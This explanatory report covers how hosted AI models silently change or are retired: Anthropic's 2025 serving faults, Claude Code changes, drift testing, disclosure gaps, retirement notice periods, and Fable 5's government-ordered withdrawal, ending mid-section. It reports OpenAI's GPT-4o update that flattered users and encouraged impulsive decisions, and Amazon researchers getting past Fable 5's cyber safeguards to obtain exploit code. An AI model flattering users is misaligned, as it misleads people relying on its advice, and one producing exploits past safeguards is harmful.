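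Claude uses the Microsoft connector when someone asks it to look at their Microsoft data, so a failed connector should not stop people from logging in or disrupt API customers who never use it. This doesn't fit the explanation in *Слідом за Microsoft збої почалися у Claude* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, which suggested that Microsoft's failure had probably caused Claude's through the connectors. Anthropic also described the login fault and the connector issue separately, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Claude Login and Service Problems on Nov. 13* (2026) notes.

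A link by another route is still possible, because Anthropic runs one version of Claude on Microsoft's Azure machines and some companies' employees may log in to Claude with Microsoft accounts. No public evidence shows that either arrangement played a part on 13 November, and the cause of the login fault is unknown.

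## Models that change without notice

A model's behavior can change without warning to customers, and sometimes without the provider knowing. In August and September 2025, three faults at Anthropic lowered the quality of Claude's answers for weeks while the service stayed up.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own software, and Anthropic aims for equal quality on all of them. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), attributes all three faults to this software.

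The earliest fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Engineers had set up these servers for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, and ordinary requests got worse answers there. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

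The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. Some customers therefore had long runs of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A small error rate can affect that many people over a month. If each new conversation had a 0.8% chance of going to a wrong server, a developer who started 45 conversations would have had a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

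Customers who bought Claude through Amazon or Google were mostly unaffected. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it did not reach all of Bedrock until 18 September, according to Anthropic's *最近発生した 3 件の問題のポストモーテム* (2025), a Japanese translation of the postmortem.

On 25 August engineers misconfigured the TPU servers behind the Claude API. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so replies to English prompts could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

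The hardest fault to diagnose was in the software that picks each token. It chooses at random among the most likely tokens, keeping just enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. The model is spread over dozens of chips, which makes sorting all the probabilities slow, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method. This method should have risked mistakes only among very unlikely tokens. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. If a model gives "Paris" a 90% chance of being the next word and the software drops it, the software has to pick from words that together had only a 10% chance.

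A workaround had hidden this problem since December 2024. Engineers added it after finding that the most likely token was sometimes dropped when a customer turned randomness off. They attributed the error to rounding, because some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the parts could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 they fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which exposed the faulty approximation.

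The fault affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, and then replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The repair also changed Claude's behaviour slightly, and McAllister notes that some customers might need to adjust their sampling settings. The routing fault is the only one for which Anthropic published shares of affected requests.

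### Why customers noticed first

Customers began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, and engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

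Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety tests, speed measurements and manual trials by engineers, then releases it to a small group of users first. None of these checks caught the faults. The benchmark scores were noisy, and a few bad tokens may barely change them because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic was not running its quality tests continuously on the live systems, and a test sent to a correctly configured server can't detect that customers' requests are going to other servers. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

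Anthropic's status record, *Model output quality* (2025), credits "detailed community reports" with helping to isolate the bugs. Its notice of 9 September listed two faults, both fixed, and named Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 as affected. Customers using Opus 3 did not learn until 12 September that it had been affected too. Anthropic published its full account on 17 September, 43 days after the routing fault began.

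Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on live systems and added a check for unexpected characters. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that Anthropic's published test for the token-picking bug printed results without checking them automatically. He thought the company relied on broad quality tests where it needed small, exact ones. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind questioned whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the trouble.

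Some customers might have suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to save computing power, since Todd Underwood, its head of reliability, acknowledged capacity problems through much of July and August. Willison (2025), writing on a blog about software and AI, quotes Anthropic's response: "we never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". Nothing in the public record contradicts this, but customers cannot check it. The statement is also about intentions, and a change meant to balance the load on Anthropic's servers did unintentionally make the answers worse.

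Anthropic had given a broader reassurance in 2024. In a reply to similar complaints that Willison also reproduced, its employee Jason Clinton explained that the model was a frozen file on identical servers running the same software, and he saw no way for its behavior to drift. The faults of 2025 came from the software and the routing, while the model file stayed the same.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

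The next wave of complaints was about Claude Code. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The API had not changed.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests the answers got only slightly worse. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints that Claude Code had become less intelligent, Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. The model stayed the same and users were told, but the change comes close to what the company says it never does, because Anthropic knowingly accepted somewhat weaker answers in return for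 speed.

On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for an hour. Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so the model carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself. They also seem to have used up their allowances faster, because each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have cached. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff, and engineers took more than a week to find it.

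After weeks of testing had shown no harm, Anthropic instructed the model on 16 April to keep final replies under about 100 words unless a task needed more. Wider testing then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change reached different users at different times, so the symptoms varied widely, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open with users, according to Fortune (2026). It reset all subscribers' usage limits, promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, and said more of its staff would use the public version.

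### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Although OpenAI had tested the update, the new model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

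OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models towards higher scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, seems to have weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

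OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to launch. The user trial was badly suited to catching flattery because it measured whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that it had put too little detail in its release notes. A manager using ChatGPT that weekend to find weaknesses in a business plan would have got fewer objections, with no error message or notice to explain why. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

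### Measuring whether a model has changed

Users' impressions of whether a model has changed are unreliable, because people also change how they use it and grow less impressed with it, so researchers send the same requests at different times and compare the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely reported attempt, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) still cites this figure as evidence of drift.

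Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the June version had only started to put formatting marks around its code. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had run the whole reply, marks included, and readers mistook the change of format for a loss of ability. When the researchers later removed the marks, the June version scored 70%, against 52% for the March version. In the paper's first version, they had also asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, using only primes, and reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the model had moved from nearly always answering yes to nearly always answering no, so the test was a poor measure of its skill at arithmetic.

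A business that ran the code automatically would still have seen most of it fail in June because the format had changed, even if the model had become better at programming.

A statistical test can detect a change without any judgement about which answers are better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing* to find out whether companies that host Meta's Llama models serve them as Meta published them. The test takes repeated answers to the same prompts from a reference copy and from the service, and measures how similar answers are within each set and between the two:

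difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model says yes in 8 of 10 tries while the service says yes in 5 of 10. If similarity is the chance that two answers drawn at random are identical, it is 0.68 within the reference set, 0.50 within the service's set and 0.50 between them, and the difference is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To test whether chance could explain this difference, one can mix the 20 answers, split them at random into two sets of ten, and repeat this many times. About 35% of such splits give a difference of at least 0.18, so ten tries are too few to show that the service differs from the reference model. With 100 tries each and the same proportions, fewer than one split in ten thousand would give a difference that large.

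The researchers compared longer answers character by character and combined the results from many prompts. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test caught a typical alteration, such as storing the weights at lower precision, about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services hosting Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, though the answers were not necessarily worse.

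Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a reference copy of Claude or GPT. Their customers can only check for changes by comparing current answers with ones they saved earlier, so they have to start saving answers before anything goes wrong.

### What providers disclose

Customers would need fewer such tests if providers documented their changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine model developers and seven services that host models. They scored the developers on 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. The average score was 16.4, or 44%. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with Anthropic at 20 and Google at 18.

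| What customers can find | Developers that provide it |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documented names that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both) |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
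| A way to verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Release notes recorded new models and prices far more reliably than changes to models already in use. Model names confuse even specialists. Abraham and Bucknall list `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias in one passage, but in another they describe names of that generation as fixed, as Anthropic's documentation does.

Six of the nine developers also have contract terms that could restrict independent testing. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score after adjusting for questions that did not apply to it, explicitly forbids benchmarking. The other five have broader bans on building competing products.

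One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence behind each score but did not rescore the companies. The results also cannot show how often silent changes happen, because undisclosed changes do not appear in the documents. Better release notes would have helped with GPT-4o in April 2025 but not with Claude's corrupted output that August, because a provider can't disclose a fault it hasn't found.

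Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log any change to the software around a model, including routing and standing instructions, within a fixed period. Under this rule, Anthropic's traffic change of 29 August would have appeared in a public log, where customers could have compared it with their own rising error counts. Larger shifts in behaviour would require updated documentation, and large changes in ability would require a new safety evaluation. The proposal's thresholds are only illustrative.

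### A sentence in front of the data

Suppose a shop uses a model to sort customers' emails and instructs it to reply only with data in JSON format, such as `{"department": "returns", "urgent": false}`. A program reads each reply and forwards the email. One day the model starts to write "Here is the classification you asked for:" before the data. The program expects the reply to begin with a brace, so it stops with an error.

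The model has chosen the right department, and the provider's status page shows full availability. If the shop's program sends replies it can't read to a general inbox instead of stopping, staff may not notice the problem until the inbox fills up.

Models sometimes ignore instructions about output format. Chishti and colleagues gave seven Claude models 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its data in an extra layer. The trial was small and mostly compared models with different names, so it is better evidence about the risks of upgrading than about silent changes. In one case, Sonnet 4's code failed a test that it had passed the day before. The researchers took this as a sign of a silent change, but with so few runs it could be chance.

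They propose a defence with three parts. A "production contract" states what the application needs from the model. Fixed test requests, grouped by type of risk, check whether the model meets those needs. A "compatibility gate" then compares each group's results with that group's threshold and holds up a new version that falls short. For a coding assistant, they suggest requiring that more than 95% of programs pass their tests, all structured replies have the right format, and no code contains a security violation.

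The shop could save 100 old emails with the correct department for each, send them to the model every day, and score format and sorting separately. Suppose the new version adds its sentence to 5% of replies but sorts better than the old one:

| Test | Required | Old behaviour | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program can read the reply | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Department is right, ignoring extra text | 90% | 94% | 99% |
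| Average of the two | – | 97% | 97% |

The average is the same, but the gate fails the new behaviour on format.

The shop needs more test requests to catch a rarer fault. If the extra sentence appears in 5% of replies, 25 requests have a 72% chance of including at least one, and 100 requests have a 99.4% chance. The Anthropic routing fault had an initial rate of 0.8%, so the shop would have needed 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server even once, and that server might still have given an acceptable answer.

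A strict threshold also produces false alarms. If the old model broke the format once in a thousand replies, a daily test of 100 emails would fail about three times a month even if the model had not changed. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to set thresholds and how often to repeat each test. A shop could rerun a failed test before acting on it.

Testing a new model version before adopting it works best when the customer decides when to switch. A silent change is already live by the time a scheduled test detects it, so the test can only limit how long the damage lasts. Once the change is detected, the business could rewrite its instructions or move to a fallback model that has passed the same tests.

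### What pinning a snapshot protects against

Customers can avoid some changes by pinning a snapshot, which means using a model's fixed name in every request instead of an alias. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 had separate dated names, so a customer who had pinned the March version would have kept its format until OpenAI retired that version. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

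Pinning fixes only the weights.

| What changes | Does a pinned snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An alias moves to a newer version | Yes |
| A fault enters the routing or token-picking software, as at Anthropic in 2025 | No |
| A product built on the model gets new instructions or settings, as Claude Code did in 2026 | No |
| The provider tightens its safety filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after its return in July 2026 | No |
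| The customer moves to another seller of the same model | No |
| The provider retires the snapshot | No |

The same model can behave differently when bought from a different seller. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts can also store the same weights at different levels of precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision for each model. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployed version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can confirm that today's version is identical to the one it tested. The big developers offer nothing equivalent for their own models.

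Pinning can also make the eventual change harder to handle. A customer who stays on one snapshot while the provider releases three more avoids three small changes in behaviour, but has to handle all of them at once when the provider shuts down the old snapshot.

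## Retired models and the notice customers get

Pinning a snapshot works only until the provider switches it off, and most models now last less than two years. How much notice a customer gets depends on the seller as well as the developer, because a cloud company can keep a model running after its developer has retired it.

### What the providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a main model, and at least three for specialised versions and image generators. Preview models, which are early releases, may get only about two weeks' notice, so OpenAI advises businesses not to build important products on them unless they can switch models quickly. It can also retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

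Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but only for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google Cloud sets no fixed notice period. It announces a model's retirement date after the next stable version comes out, and stops accepting new users of the old model a month before that date.

Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch. A main model on Azure normally runs for 18 months, up from about a year under Microsoft's 2025 policy, and new customers can't use it after the first 12 months. Microsoft names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because one chosen earlier might be out of date by the time customers moved.

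Amazon gives either six months' or 45 days' notice before retiring a model launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, depending on the period listed in the model's documentation, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Older models get at least six months' notice, but under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* the developer can raise the price after the first three months. After those three months, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to the software blog Barking Iguana. Customers may also lose access to an old model early if they don't use it for 15 days, which makes it a poor fallback.

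| Seller | Minimum notice | Preview models | Requests after the date | Paying for more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised and image models | Sometimes about 2 weeks | Fail | Sometimes, through dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No promise unless publicly released | Fail (error 404) | None listed |
| Google | No fixed period | 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Error 404 on Vertex AI, often a redirect on the Gemini API | None listed |
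| Microsoft Azure | 60 days | 30 days | Automatic upgrade or error 410 | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months, or 45 days for some newer models | No separate preview stage | Fail | Yes for older models, and otherwise by private arrangement with the developer |

Sellers can retire the same model on different days. Anthropic switched off Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own API on 19 February 2026, while Amazon Bedrock customers had until 28 April, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Some affected users have no contract with the developer. Make, which sells workflow automation, had to warn its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

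### Errors, redirects and automatic upgrades

An error stops the application, so somebody notices. A redirect keeps it running, but on a model the customer may never have tested.

Google redirected two widely used models on its Gemini API on 1 December 2026. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash and are billed at that model's price, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. The newer model also rejects some requests that the old one accepted. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells customers to remove "prefilled" turns, in which the customer writes the start of the model's reply, such as the opening brace of JSON data. An application that relies on prefilled turns could break despite the redirect.

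Google had moved the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 several times. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a thread on Google's forum, a business was preparing for a shutdown on 17 June 2026 and worried that the only replacements were preview models. By May, Google Cloud was promising no retirement before 16 October. On 3 August Google removed the Gemini API's shutdown dates, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. On 18 September Google limited the models to existing users but stated that they were "not deprecated". It deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later with 29 days' notice, which was all the time left to a firm that had relied on the September statement. A firm that had hurried to meet the June date had finished more than five months earlier than it needed to.

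Azure lets many customers choose whether a standard deployment upgrades when a new default version appears, upgrades only when its current version is retired, or stops working at retirement. Customers who reserve capacity have to upgrade manually. On 31 March 2026 Azure upgraded two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in eight regions where Microsoft had not previously offered GPT-5.1 as a standard regional deployment. Customers there could test GPT-5.1 beforehand only through another type of deployment.

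### How long models last

The table covers eleven models retired or redirected in 2025 and 2026, including every main version of Anthropic's Sonnet from 3 to 4.5. For Anthropic and OpenAI models, the starting date comes from the snapshot's name and can be slightly earlier than the public release.

| Model | Starting date | Notice | Retired or redirected | Life in days | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
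| Claude Sonnet 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 21 Jan 2025 | 21 Jul 2025 | 508 | 181 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | 22 Oct 2024 | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 371 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 365 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 397 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 927 | 184 |
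| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 893 | 184 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 675 | 184 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 481 | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 532 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 56 | 0 |

The retired models had a median life of 481 days, about 16 months, and customers got a median of 103 days' notice. A different choice of models would change both figures, but the differences between companies are large.

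Anthropic has kept its promise to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but its notices have become shorter. The four it gave in the first ten months of 2025 ranged from 76 to 189 days, while the six since December 2025 have all been between 60 and 62. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, so customers can plan before the formal notice arrives.

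OpenAI gave GPT-4 Turbo and o1 the six months' notice that is its minimum for main models, but it gave less for some later retirements. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, half the minimum, and OpenAI gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period in its list.

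Google's notice varied most. It began sending Gemini 3.7 Flash requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks after releasing the older model, with no earlier warning in its changelog. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October 2026 and, with two weeks' notice, will redirect its requests to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, 63 days after the release. On 15 June, Google gave Gemini API customers 15 days' notice that it would close three Veo video models, although its cloud documentation had listed the date by May.

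A provider can also retire a recommended replacement soon afterwards. In June 2026 OpenAI told customers of its older image models to move to `gpt-image-2`. By November it had announced that it would shut down `gpt-image-2` on 10 February 2027.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI has spent more than a year withdrawing GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it reversed in April 2025. It first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After users who liked the older model's tone protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and chief executive Sam Altman promised ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026), a Nigerian business news site. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming.

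On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final removal from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, which was set for 13 February along with the removal of several other older models. By then 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Some of them complained that GPT-5.2 had a different manner, partly because of added safeguards against unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's six-month minimum notice period covers the API but not ChatGPT.

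According to OpenAI, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts kept GPT-4o longer, until 3 April, in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular task. Developers' access ended at different times for different model names.

| Where customers used GPT-4o | End | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, most accounts | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
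| ChatGPT, business customers' custom GPTs | 3 April 2026 | 64 days |
| API, May 2024 snapshot | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| API, August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

Some developers had to switch models twice. OpenAI recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` to users of `chatgpt-4o-latest`, then retired the replacement on 23 July 2026, 156 days after it retired the original. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was also encouraging developers to use GPT-5.1 itself for most new work. OpenAI will retire that model on 1 April 2027.

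### Sora and other closed products

Retired chat models usually have a successor, but OpenAI listed no replacement for Sora 2, its video generator. On 24 March 2026 it told developers that it would remove the Sora 2 models and the whole Videos API on 24 September, giving six months' notice in line with its policy. The oldest snapshot had lasted 353 days. The notice gave no reason, so it's unclear how much cost or weak demand contributed to the decision. Because OpenAI removed the API as well as the models, a company with a video product built on Sora had to find another provider and rewrite the connection.

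Azure customers faced an earlier deadline. In *Azure AI Foundry Sora 2 retirement date feels too early*, Alex (2026) asked Microsoft on 5 May about a warning that a Sora 2 deployment would stop working on 2 June, almost four months before OpenAI's own date.

OpenAI has also closed tools that customers used alongside its models. It gave a year's notice before closing the Assistants API in August 2026, and provided a guide to its replacement. It gave about six months' notice for Agent Builder and for Evals, a platform for testing models' answers, both due to close on 30 November 2026. Evals became read-only a month earlier, so customers who relied on it to choose a successor to GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December, first had to move their tests to other software.

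The end of OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train an existing model further on their own examples, may be harder to work around. OpenAI closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop all new training jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the models they were built on. After that, customers without another arrangement can't repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model and will have to try to get similar results from instructions alone or switch providers.

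### What a migration involves

Switching an application to a new model may take one line of code, but finding out how the new model behaves differently takes longer. baeke.info (2026), a blog summarising Microsoft's migration advice, warns that a new model can drop fields from structured data, write longer summaries or use tools in a different order while error rates stay flat.

Engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks recommend treating prompts as specifications of how the system should behave. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, advise companies to save each version of a prompt and to rerun saved test cases, such as the shop's old emails in the previous section, whenever the model changes. Public benchmarks can't replace these tests because they don't cover the company's own work.

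The firm may also have to drop old settings. Anthropic's newest API version rejects `temperature`, which controls the randomness in a model's answers, so a customer who used it to keep replies consistent has to rely on instructions instead. The new model may also cost more to run even if prices stay the same. Google warns that Gemini 4 Carbon may use more tokens than Argon on hard tasks, which raises the bill and slows replies. If the old model had passed a review of how it handles personal data or dangerous requests, the new model needs its own review.

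Sometimes no replacement suits the task. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, another thread on Google's forum, a developer reported that only a retiring preview model did a particular job reliably. The developer said Gemini 3 Flash gave false answers 90% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 was slow and too expensive. This is one developer's report about one task, but a provider's general recommendation can't account for such cases.

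There are few published measurements of the work involved in switching models. The developers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 switched within a day, but they could read each answer and correct it. A company whose software acts on the answers has more to check. Suppose it has 40 prompts with 100 saved cases each, and the new model's answer differs in an important way in 10% of the cases. Reading those 400 answers at three minutes each would take 20 hours, not counting the time to rewrite prompts and rerun the cases.

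### Four months of approval and 60 days of notice

Reviewing a new model often takes longer than testing it. Suppose a bank needs four months to approve a new model, and in April 2026 it was using Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API.

- 14 April: Anthropic gives notice, and the bank starts its review the same day.
- 15 June: Sonnet 4 shuts down.
- 14 August: the bank approves a replacement.

The bank has no approved model for 60 days. In general,

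gap = approval time − notice period,

which here is 122 − 62 days.

Starting earlier would have helped the bank only if a suitable model had been available to review. The bank had to begin by 15 February to finish by 15 June. The replacement Make recommended was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's earliest retirement date for that model implies a release on 17 February. If the bank had begun that day, it would have finished two days late. It could instead have reviewed Sonnet 4.5 the previous autumn, but Anthropic retired that model on 30 November 2026.

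A firm like this has to plan around the earliest possible retirement date before it receives any notice. If a model lasts only a year and the review takes the first four months, the firm can use the model for eight months and must begin the next review halfway through them.

Buying the same model from a different seller can give a customer enough time to review a replacement. If the bank had begun its four-month review when Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's retirement on 28 October 2025, it would have finished on 28 February 2026, nine days after the model left Anthropic's API but two months before it left Amazon Bedrock. The bank would have about two months to spare under OpenAI's usual six months' notice, but would finish a month late under the 92 days OpenAI gave GPT-4o customers. If the provider redirected requests to another model, the bank's data would start going to a model it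 had not approved.

### Why providers retire models

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Google gave a similar reason when it restricted Gemini 2.5 in September 2026. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the company's April 2026 explanation that having fewer models would improve reliability and make choosing one simpler. OpenAI had earlier cited declining use.

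Old models tie up servers because each has to be loaded into the chips' memory before it can answer, and the provider needs spare copies in case some fail. Suppose a provider has 10,000 servers and keeps at least five for each model in each of eight regions. A model with 0.1% of the traffic needs only ten servers for its traffic, but it occupies 40. Thirty such models would take up 12% of the servers to handle 3% of the traffic.

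Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces customers to migrate, prevents researchers from repeating or extending earlier studies, and carries risks to safety and to the models' welfare. According to Hong, in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, the company interviews models before it retires them. It has also committed to keeping the weights of its models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. But customers can't send requests to stored weights, and Anthropic has given no date for bringing any retired model back.

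## June 2026: two Claude models withdrawn by government order

AI providers normally give customers weeks or months of notice before retiring a model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, less than five hours after the US government ordered it to restrict them. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but customers everywhere, including Americans, lost access to Fable 5 until 1 July.

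### From release to order in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

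Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

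Anthropic and the administration give different accounts of the next day, both reported in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, wrote that it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

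The written order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply and apologised to customers for what it called a misunderstanding.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped Americans too

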